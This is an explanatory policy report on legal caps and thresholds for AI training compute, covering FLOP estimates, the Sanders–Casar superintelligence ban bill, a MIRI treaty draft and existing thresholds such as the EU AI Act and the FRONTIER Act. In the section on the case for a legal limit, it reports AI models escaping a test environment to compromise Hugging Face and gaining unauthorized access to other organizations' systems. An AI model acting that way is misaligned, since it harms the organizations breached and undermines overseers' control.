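# Fixed legal caps on AI training: whether they can be justified, and how exemptions and adjustments weaken them

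## What a fixed cap on AI training is, and how large the numbers are

A fixed cap on AI training is a limit, written into a statute or treaty, above which nobody may train or build an AI system. Lawmakers can state it as a number of arithmetic operations (a compute cap) or as a description of what the finished system must not be able to do (a capability cap). People who propose such limits mostly fear that a sufficiently capable system would act outside human control. Opponents expect the losses in medicine, science and productivity to outweigh the reduction in risk. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar brought the question to the US Congress in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is in committee in both chambers, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

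Compute, the processing power used in training, appeals to regulators because they can find and count it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to police training through the chips themselves, gives the usual reasons. Large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, so an inspector can detect them. Governments can use export controls and licenses to keep advanced chips from a buyer, and the operations used in training can be counted. Training data and algorithms are much harder to track. However, lawmakers are worried about what the system can do, and the number of operations is only a proxy for that.

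### Counting the operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model. People easily confuse it with a computer's speed, which is measured in operations per second. A cluster of chips that sustained 10^18 operations per second would need about 116 days to perform 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), and a cluster a hundred times faster would need a little over a day. Under a compute cap, both runs count as the same size. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, used both measures to set reporting duties. Ansari notes one threshold for a model's training compute and another, 10^20 operations per second, for a cluster's capacity.

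Outsiders can estimate the total from two facts about a model. A language model consists of parameters, adjustable numbers that the training process sets, and it learns from tokens, the words and fragments of words into which software splits text. The rule is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues calculated that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text. To predict what comes after a token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for every parameter, so this forward pass takes two operations per parameter. The training software then works backward through the model to find how each parameter should change to reduce the error. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations, or four per parameter.

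Meta's Llama 3 405B, released in July 2024, is a convenient example because the company published its parameter count, training tokens and total compute. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). At 6 operations per parameter, each token took 2.43 × 10^12 operations. Multiplying that by 15.6 × 10^12 tokens gives 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, in line with Meta's own figure of 3.8 × 10^25.

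Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, Meta could have trained the same model on only about 4.1 trillion tokens (10^25 divided by 2.43 × 10^12 operations per token), a little over a quarter of the text it used. Or it could have kept all the text and trained a smaller model, of about 107 billion parameters. A compute cap limits only the product of parameters and tokens, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes a direct trade-off between the two. Developers already make this trade-off for commercial reasons. Meta trained its smaller Llama 3 models for much longer than would make the best use of training compute alone, because a small model trained on a lot of text performs better for what it costs to run.

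The rule is an approximation, and a statute would have to settle some points that researchers can leave open. Kaplan and colleagues dropped a term that grows with the length of text the model reads at once, because it was small for the models they studied. They also left out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers as they enter the model, which the later Chinchilla study counted. "Mixture-of-experts" models raise another question, because they send each token through only part of the network. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data that estimates the compute behind many open models, counts only the parameters active for each token. By that method, the estimate for a model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, would be a twentieth of what its full size suggests. Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10^25 covers pre-training, the long first stage on raw text, but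 not the later stages in which the company tuned the model to follow instructions.

This matters little for a run at nearly four times the limit, but it could decide whether a company that planned a run at 95 percent of the limit has broken the law. An official could not simply look up the answer, either. Ansari finds that compute regulation in the EU and the United States has relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

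### Where 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 fall

Each of these numbers is ten times the one before. When developers do not publish a model's training compute, the main public source is Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a database of notable models with estimates of the operations used to train them. Kumar and Manning (2025) used that database in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* to forecast how many models would cross the thresholds in existing regulation. Figures for older models come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). The table lists some well-known systems in order of training compute, with the three possible limits among them.

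| Model or limit | Training compute (FLOP) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters (OpenAI, 2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* |
| *Limit of 10^24* | | |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba, 2025) | 1.7 × 10^24 | *UberWeb* |
| PaLM 540B (Google, 2022) | 2.5 × 10^24 | *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* |
| *Limit of 10^25* | | |
| Llama 3 405B (Meta, 2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
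| Gemini Ultra (Google, 2023) | 5 × 10^25 | Kumar and Manning |
| *Limit of 10^26* | | |
| Two public models by April 2025 | above 10^26 | Kumar and Manning |

A limit of 10^24 operations would be severe enough to rule out Qwen3-8B, which has only 8 billion parameters but exceeds the limit because Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens. A limit of 10^25 would allow that model but is still well below the largest current training runs. By 2023, Google had trained a model with five times that much compute. Epoch estimates that in April 2025 about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 and two were above 10^26.

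Those counts are now a year and a half old and have surely risen. Kumar and Manning cite growth in training compute of four to five times a year over the past decade. At that pace, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about a year and a half. They forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26 (90 percent intervals). They expect their middle estimates to be too low because the forecast extends trends from 2017 to 2023 and the database covers only models that meet a notability test.

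A cap at 10^25 would therefore bar companies from repeating training runs they carried out years ago, unless it exempted those runs. A ban on training would not by itself remove models that already exist. The cap's effect on what systems can do is harder to judge from the table, because improving algorithms reduce the compute needed for the same ability each year.

Such a cap would also cover few projects but a great deal of computing. Kumar and Manning estimate that in 2023 about 90 percent of the compute used to train released models went into those within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra. Because the cap is fixed while training runs grow, the number of new models reaching it would rise every year. By contrast, they expect a threshold that moves with the frontier, set at a tenth of the largest run to date, to cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year.

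### Caps, triggers and pauses

The same number can have quite different legal effects. Suppose Meta wanted to retrain Llama 3 405B from scratch, using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

A compute cap of 10^25 operations would forbid any larger training run, even if the model were harmless and the company careful. In Ansari's survey, such caps appear only as proposals. One proposal, for a "Global Compute Pause Button", would build the limit into hardware that stops a job once it reaches a set number of operations.

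Under the EU's AI Act, which also uses 10^25, Meta could lawfully go ahead with the training, but it would have to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The EU number is therefore a trigger threshold, as is California's 10^26. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs* describes a US Treasury rule that prohibits certain investments in Chinese companies whose AI systems took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. This rule isn't a cap on training either, because it restricts American investors and leaves the developer free to continue.

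A capability cap applies regardless of how much computation was used to train a model. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities in most fields, or that could take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. This part of the bill would allow Llama 3 405B, which Meta ranked with GPT-4, because it falls far short of that description, but would prohibit a much smaller model that met it.

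A temporary pause needs a threshold that determines who must stop and an event that lets them start again. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, describes a permanent ban and a temporary pause that would last until a new federal agency was running and had made rules for reviewing models. The Standard reports that the threshold in the House bill is 10^25 operations, counting both integer and floating-point, and that the head of the agency would adjust it every year. Meta could not train its model during the pause. After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

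The number in the bill determines who has to wait during the pause, and an official can change it. The permanent part of the bill contains no number, so the number is not a fixed cap. In practice, the difference between a pause and a cap may be smaller than this suggests. The pause ends when the agency opens, so it would continue if Congress never funded the agency.

### Precise rules and flexible standards

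The choice between a number and a description raises an old question in legal theory. Its best-known economic treatment is *Rules Versus Standards*, a 1992 article by Louis Kaplow, an economist and lawyer at Harvard. Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when somebody works out what the law requires. With a rule, lawmakers do it before anyone acts, for example by studying the roads and setting a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed, a court does it afterward for the case in front of it. Rules therefore take more work to write but less to apply, because under a standard drivers have to guess what a court would think and the court has to inquire each time. The extra work of writing a rule is worthwhile when the same conduct comes up often, since lawmakers do it once for all the cases.

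For AI training, this reasoning supports a standard in one respect and a rule in another. Large runs are few, with some thirty public models above 10^25 by April 2025, so a regulator could examine each one, which favors a standard. Timing favors a rule, because if the danger is real, a court that decides after training whether a system was too powerful may decide too late. Under a standard, an office of experts would therefore have to approve runs in advance. A capability cap has much the same difficulty, because somebody has to judge whether a particular system surpasses human beings "in most fields", even though the cap looks like a fixed limit.

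Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two corporate lawyers, think that FLOP thresholds measure the wrong thing. They still want a bright line of some sort, because they expect a qualitative test with several parts to create too much uncertainty and chill innovation. They object that any FLOP number will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Every rule has this fault to some degree (a limit of 55 miles an hour is too slow for an empty highway and too fast in fog). For a compute cap, the seriousness of the fault depends on how closely compute tracks danger, and on whether anyone can correct the number when compute becomes a worse measure of danger.

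### Three positions

Some people want the legislature itself to fix the limit in law, to stop companies from "building machines humans cannot control", as the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* puts it. Others expect any number to go out of date, so they want expert regulators to be able to change it, as the EU's AI Office may already do. A third group thinks government should not limit AI development at all. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a technology-policy think tank, calls banning advances in AI "a profound mistake".

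They disagree partly about how dangerous advanced AI is, but much of the disagreement concerns law and measurement. They differ on whether courts would accept a cap as a public-welfare measure, and on whether an amount of compute or a description of abilities can serve as the basis for a legal limit for more than a few years. Fixed limits in other fields offer some evidence of how long a number lasts once it is law. A cap that is strict on paper can also lose most of its force, depending on who may grant exemptions, suspend the limit in an emergency or change the number.

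## The case for a limit written into law

People who want the legislature to set the limit point out that a few companies now choose how powerful the next AI system will be, and that each of them worries about falling behind the others. When Sanders announced his bill on 3 September 2026, his office cited incidents from that summer, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes. OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during tests, and a Meta model hacked another company. The major developers had said they would halt or pause if the technology outpaced their safeguards, but Sanders's office said none of them had taken meaningful steps to back this up.

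Casar made the same complaint about voluntary commitments, which let each company decide how much risk to take. He said no other industry works that way, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He does not want to stop all AI, and he told reporters he was excited about the medical breakthroughs it could bring. But he and Sanders think some systems should never exist, and that Congress should ban them before anyone can build one. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that British lawmakers have a similar bill.

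### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, a day later. A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce both the temporary pause and the permanent ban.

The pause would start immediately and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026). During the pause, The Standard reports, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that had not yet been released. (Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a model to a particular use.) Models already on the market could apparently stay there, but only unchanged.

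The ban on modification makes the pause much broader than a cap on large training runs. Anyone can download Llama 3 405B, which is above the threshold. A hospital that fine-tuned its own copy on a billion tokens of medical text would use about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the original training, but it would still be modifying a covered system. Read literally, the rule would also stop a developer from retraining a released model to correct a fault. The sponsors do have a reason to ban modification. Much of the improvement in models now comes from training done after pre-training, so a pause that allowed this later training would let developers keep improving existing models.

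The pause has no fixed end date. It would last until the safety rules were made and the new department was fully staffed. A president could therefore prolong it by delaying the rules or leaving posts empty. Even a president who disliked the department would have to staff it if they wanted training to resume. The courts might also have to decide whether a department with some vacancies counts as fully staffed.

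After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department, Stan reports. It would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call. Under this licensing system, a company could train a model with 10^26 or 10^27 operations if the department agreed, so the bill's number would change from a cap to a threshold above which companies need permission.

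The permanent ban covers both superintelligence and any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill describes as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Del Schlangen, a critic of the bill who quotes its text in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), counts six such traits. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another concerns breaking into computers. Roll Call also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of these traits, and using it only inside a company would count as deployment.

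Schlangen points out that the sponsors' own press release attributes two of the forbidden abilities to current AI models: hacking into computers and automating research to build smarter AI. By that description, the bill would outlaw systems that the leading companies already run. The sponsors may well intend this. In a statement reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar said the bill would "immediately halt other dangerous AI capabilities", and he gave AI that develops new AI in place of humans as an example. Under the one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a company could keep its model if it removed the forbidden ability. But removing an ability means modifying the model. If both provisions applied at once, a developer could be banned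 from possessing its model as it stood and also from changing it.

A person who recklessly breached certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry, The Standard reports. Legal action could also force a company to dissolve permanently, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty." Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

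Recklessness generally means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. Schlangen objects that the bill would therefore punish people who never intended to break the law. But requiring intent would leave the ban with little force, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so almost nobody would be guilty of intending a particular trait. Still, researchers would find it hard to know which risks a jury would later consider serious, because the bill covers anything that "could lead to" superintelligence.

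The department would work with the State Department toward international agreements to ban superintelligence, and the sponsors also want to use export controls. The domestic pause would take effect whether or not these measures were in place.

The bill has little chance in its present form. The Los Angeles Times reported long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, although some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but asked for a more measured approach. Both versions lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless they pass first. Casar is already planning for the next Congress. In November 2026 he proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, and he thought it might attract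 some Republicans. The day before he first called for such a ban, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. According to Reason, METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

### Limiting buildings instead of training

Sanders had proposed a different kind of limit six months earlier in S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). That bill would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress enacts legislation to protect the public from the dangers of AI. He introduced it on 25 March 2026, and the U.S. Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, which later also received S. 5493.

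A ban on construction is easier to enforce than a cap on training, because a large building site is hard to hide. It also limits the computing power available for running models, which a cap on training does not do. But it leaves training lawful, and a company could train a model of any size in its existing data centers by running them for longer. A company that sustained 10^20 operations per second for a year would perform about 3 × 10^27 operations, three hundred times the threshold in the later bill. Congress would have to pass another law to lift the moratorium on construction, whereas the executive branch could end the pause on training by setting up a department.

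### Treaties with a fixed number

Because the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act uses its number only for a temporary pause and for licensing, the clearest proposals for a compute cap come from outside Congress. In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Its main provision would ban developing AI systems above a level of compute that the member countries would agree on. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, proposed capping training at 10^27 operations per system and running a system at 10^20 operations per second.

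The strictest of these proposals, and the most detailed, appeared in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers have long argued that superintelligence could cause human extinction. They want to halt dangerous advances in capability while people keep the AI applications that are safe today. Their agreement has these limits:

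| Training compute (FLOP) | Treatment under the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No monitoring of the training run |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Training allowed, with monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Training prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Prohibited |

The prohibition begins at a tenth of the number in Sanders's bill and a thousandth of Aguirre's. It would have allowed OpenAI to train GPT-3 under monitoring but barred Alibaba from training Qwen3-8B. Meta reported that each of its H100 chips performed roughly 4 × 10^14 operations per second while training Llama 3 405B. At that rate, it would take about a month for a thousand chips to reach the prohibited level or for ten to reach the monitored level. Monitoring would therefore extend to many universities and small companies.

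Without the separate limit on further training, a developer could take one of the many existing models that already exceed 10^24 operations and improve it in a series of runs, each below the main limit. Under the rule, a developer could train Llama 3 405B on about 41 billion more tokens (10^23 divided by 2.43 × 10^12 operations per token), roughly a quarter of one percent of the text Meta originally used. That is enough to adapt the model to a new task but far too little to repeat its original training. The rule is much looser for small models. A model with 8 billion parameters could be trained on about 2 trillion more tokens, because each token requires far less computation.

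Scher and colleagues would rather limit AI capability, which is what they fear. They settle for limiting compute because nobody can reliably measure a model's dangerous abilities before training it, and measuring them afterward may be too late. Countries that distrust each other also need a limit they can verify. They can track AI chips and check how the owners use them, but they might argue indefinitely over the results of an intelligence test. The draft treaty also restricts research into more efficient algorithms, because these would let developers do more with the compute it allows.

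### A harm that nobody could undo

The argument that comes first for nearly everyone in this camp concerns irreversible harm:

- A superintelligent system could escape human control and kill or disempower humanity.
- Nobody could reverse that outcome or compensate anyone for it.
- When a possible harm is this large and this final, the law should forbid the activity in advance, even if that means giving up real benefits.
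- Conclusion: the law should forbid anyone to build such a system.

Ordinary law often waits for an injury and then compensates the victim. Supporters of a legal limit argue that this approach would fail completely in an AI disaster. A mistaken ban would also do harm, since patients might die waiting for treatments that AI could have found sooner, but a later Congress could lift it. The argument does not require disaster to be likely. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, and Sanders cited him when he renewed his demands in November 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Such figures are personal judgments, because there is no record of past cases from which to calculate them.

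Opponents mainly argue that the law should not forbid the activity in advance. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported that President Trump told the United Nations he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. On that view, the benefits are too large to give up for a danger that may never arrive. Many opponents also think the danger is much less likely than Hinton does, but they can accept that it is possible and still oppose a ban because they think it would do more harm than good.

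The argument about superintelligence does not by itself justify a limit of 10^25 operations. People have used models trained above that level since 2023, and none has caused human extinction. Supporters add that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, so the limit must be well below the point where danger seems likely. That is reasonable, but a lower limit also forbids more harmless and useful systems. Nor is the uncertainty a reason to prefer 10^25 to MIRI's 10^24 or Aguirre's 10^27.

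### A number that officials can check in advance

The case for stating the limit as an amount of compute builds on the need to act early:

- The law has to stop a dangerous system before it exists.
- Nobody can reliably predict what a system will be able to do before training it.
- A developer knows before a run starts how many operations it will take, and an inspector can check the figure.
- In general, systems that take more compute to train are more dangerous.
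- Conclusion: the law should limit training compute.

A developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will use before it starts, because it must choose the model's size and the amount of training text before reserving chips. But Ansari found that regulators still depend on what developers report, so they cannot yet check the figure independently. MIRI has proposed tracking chips to make such checks possible.

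Opponents such as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn usually deny that compute is a good enough guide to danger. The MIRI researchers concede much of this, since they too treat compute as a proxy for what they want to limit. They argue that a rough guide can still support a strict limit if the limit is set well below the danger point. A cap close to that point would need a much more accurate measure, because a small error could allow a dangerous system to be trained.

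### A limit that lobbyists cannot easily move

AI companies stand to gain a lot from a higher limit. If an agency sets the limit, they can lobby its officials year after year in technical proceedings that few voters follow. To change a limit written into statute, they need a majority in both chambers of Congress and a president who will sign the change. Supporters conclude that Congress should set the limit itself and give no official the power to raise it.

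This reasoning assumes that companies can sway an agency more easily than Congress, which opponents deny. Companies lobby Congress too, and they would do so while it was choosing the number. Because statutes are hard to change, a weak limit would then be as well protected as a strong one. The economist George Stigler provided some evidence for this doubt in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He found that in the early 1930s, American states tended to set higher weight limits for trucks where farmers owned more of them and where railroads had less to lose from the competition. So interest groups can influence a precise number in law as well as an official's discretion.

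Sanders says that Congress cannot let "a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules". That is a good reason to have binding law, but it does not settle whether Congress or an agency should set the number. Under his bill, the permanent ban on superintelligence would have a statute's protection against lobbying, but the compute number would not, because the department could change it.

### A commitment that rivals can see

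The last argument, on which the two sides disagree most, is about competitors. Countries and companies race partly because each expects the others to continue. A law is public and hard to repeal, so it could convince a rival that the United States really will stop. If the rival would prefer that everyone stopped, it can then stop without fearing that the United States will pull ahead. Supporters conclude that a limit fixed in law would slow the whole race, whereas a company's promise would not, because the company could revoke it.

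A simple game shows what has to be true for this to work. Suppose a rival country values the four possible outcomes as follows, with higher numbers better for the rival:

| | The United States stops | The United States races |
|---|---|---|
| **The rival stops** | 3 | 0 |
| **The rival races** | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the probability the rival assigns to the United States stopping. Stopping is then worth 3p to the rival on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Stopping is better when 3p is greater than 1 + p, which is when p is above one half. If an American promise brings p only to 30 percent, the rival will race, but it will stop if a statute raises p to 80 percent. In this game, the law changes the rival's decision without any threat or payment.

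Opponents argue that a rival would rather win alone than stop together with the United States. On this view, the 2 in the table should be a 4, which makes racing while the United States stands still the rival's best outcome. Racing is then worth 1 + 3p, which is more than the 3p from stopping, whatever the value of p. The rival therefore always races, and an American law makes matters worse because the rival then knows it will race alone. Trump evidently sees the contest this way. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins", he said in September 2026, and he promised to keep the American lead over China.

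Whether the right number is 2 or 4 depends largely on how dangerous the rival thinks superintelligence is. A government that expected to lose control of such a system would gain little by building it first. The commitment argument therefore requires the United States to be right about the danger and China's leaders to agree, and a US statute cannot by itself persuade them.

The law would also have to be credible to rivals. Any later Congress could repeal it, and under Sanders's bill a secretary could raise the compute threshold without a vote. A rival also could not tell from the statute whether American companies and agencies were obeying it. This is why Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, asked for an agreement with China on basic inspections. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology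 industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. Under his bill, the United States would risk pausing alone, because its pause would begin while diplomats were still negotiating. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would avoid that risk by accepting the limits together and verifying each other's use of chips, but neither would have to stop until both had agreed.

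## The case for a threshold that regulators can change

Many people who fear advanced AI would use a set number of training operations to pick out the few models that should be examined, rather than ban training above that number. What the company may do next would depend on the results. Heim and Koessler gave the first full statement of this view in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They think compute should serve as an "initial filter" and almost never as the final test.

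### Why compute can select but not decide

Like the supporters of a cap, Heim and Koessler favor compute as the measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts. Compute also tracks cost. They estimate that renting the chips for a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024, and about $70 million for a run of 10^26. A high threshold therefore applies mostly to companies that can afford to test their models, and does not affect universities and small firms.

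A compute threshold is also fairly hard to cheat. A company could make its model do badly on a particular test without losing much useful ability, but if it cuts training compute while keeping the same algorithms, it gets a weaker model. The cloud company that rents out the chips can check how much compute was used without seeing the model's design or training data.

Compute is still a poor measure of danger, because the two are related only through several imperfect correlations. More compute reduces a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. A model with a lower loss can usually do more, and a more capable model can usually cause more harm. But some abilities appear suddenly, and the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Each step weakens the relationship between compute and risk. If the three correlations were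 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 (invented figures) and each factor affected only the next, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.5. Compute would then account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

Heim and Koessler conclude that a cruder measure should have milder legal consequences. They would require a company that crosses a compute threshold to notify the government and test its model. The company might also have to guard the model against theft, but it should be able to drop such precautions if the tests find little danger. Similarly, the US Environmental Protection Agency calls for a fuller study of a site when a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. Heim and Koessler would allow firmer duties where a threshold is so high that only a few rich companies reach it. Their example, which falls far short of a ban, is a duty on large cloud providers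 to check who their customers are.

A threshold that triggers testing does less harm than a cap when it covers a safe model. Suppose 30 models cross a threshold and three of them are dangerous. A trigger threshold makes the developers of the other 27 pay for tests they did not need, while a cap prevents anyone from using those 27 models. Neither rule catches a dangerous model below the threshold. Compute can therefore be good enough for choosing which models to test even if it is too crude for choosing which to ban. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives much the same reason for using compute in law, because it identifies potentially dangerous systems early, though imperfectly.

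Supporters of a cap can answer that companies still train all 30 models under the filter, including the three dangerous ones, and that testing may come too late. The breach at Hugging Face in July 2026 is good evidence for their argument. OpenAI said it "occurred during an internal evaluation", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The filter depends on tests, so it also depends on developers containing a model that nobody has yet examined.

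### Thresholds in existing law

Three laws and three federal bills take this approach, although one of the bills measures compute in dollars.

| Law or bill | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP | In force |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Models above 10^26 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
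| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Systems above 10^26 | Bill, not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Models above 10^26 | Bill, in committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Systems that took over $100 million of computing | Bill, in committee |

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The law presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk. The company has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since August 2026.

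A presumption is a rule about who has to prove what. The Commission does not have to show that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is dangerous, but the company may show that it is not. For example, a company with poor training data might use 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model that turns out weaker than ones already free to download. It could send the Commission its test results, and if the Commission agreed, the extra duties would no longer apply. The Commission can also impose the duties on a model below 10^25 after considering factors such as its number of users.

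The Act uses the number as a proxy for models that match or exceed "the most advanced" ones, a phrase Heim and Koessler take to mean the most advanced at any given time. On that reading, the presumption should become easier to rebut each year. For example, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations was near the front of the field in 2023 and is far behind it now.

The American state laws start at ten times the EU threshold and mostly require companies to disclose things. California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, also requires incident reports and protects employees who reveal safety concerns. It does not set a level of risk at which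 a company must stop, so it works largely through publicity and by holding companies to what they have published.

New York's RAISE Act requires similar disclosures and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), although developers must register from November 2026. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

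Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed something closer to a ban in September 2025. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a Department of Energy testing program and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data and model weights (the trained model's parameters). Anyone who released such a system without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill's entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in February 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). The bill lapses when this Congress ends in January 2027.

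The bill requires developers to take part in the tests but doesn't require them to pass. The department would give the company a report on the risks and recommend safeguards, and the company could then release the system anyway. The bill also sets no time limit on testing. If taking part meant waiting for the results, a slow department could delay a release for months. The ban on release doesn't apply to a system that the developer uses only inside the company.

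### Audits and orders instead of a limit

In July 2026, two bipartisan bills went further into what happens after a model crosses the threshold. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which also starts at 10^26 operations. It counts fine-tuning and other later training toward the total. Heim and Koessler had advised against this in 2024, when fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, but later training has since become much more important. The duties grow with the size of the company, measured over the previous three years:

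| Developer of a model above 10^26 | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any developer | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an auditor each year to check that the company follows it |
| Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether the plan is good enough, with a report at least every six months |

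The annual audit checks only whether a company followed its plan. A company could follow a weak plan perfectly and pass, so the bill also makes the largest developers pay for a licensed review of the plan itself. The safeguards count as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A very useful model could therefore lawfully carry more risk than a less useful one. People who want a cap to prevent extinction would reject that trade, because no benefit would make up for the loss.

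The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce stop training. If the Secretary found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend its development, its release or even its use inside the company. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a fresh finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Unlike a cap, an order would apply to one named model and require evidence about it.

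There is a large gap between the reviews and the orders. When a reviewer finds a weakness, the company must explain within two weeks what it will do, and the reviewer must say whether that is enough. But this part of the bill penalizes only withholding access or reports and making misleading statements. A company that openly declined to fix a problem might face no penalty until the danger became imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill and promotes independent verification, wants the government to be able to act earlier. On 19 November, Trahan proposed letting officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. She had not published the new text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

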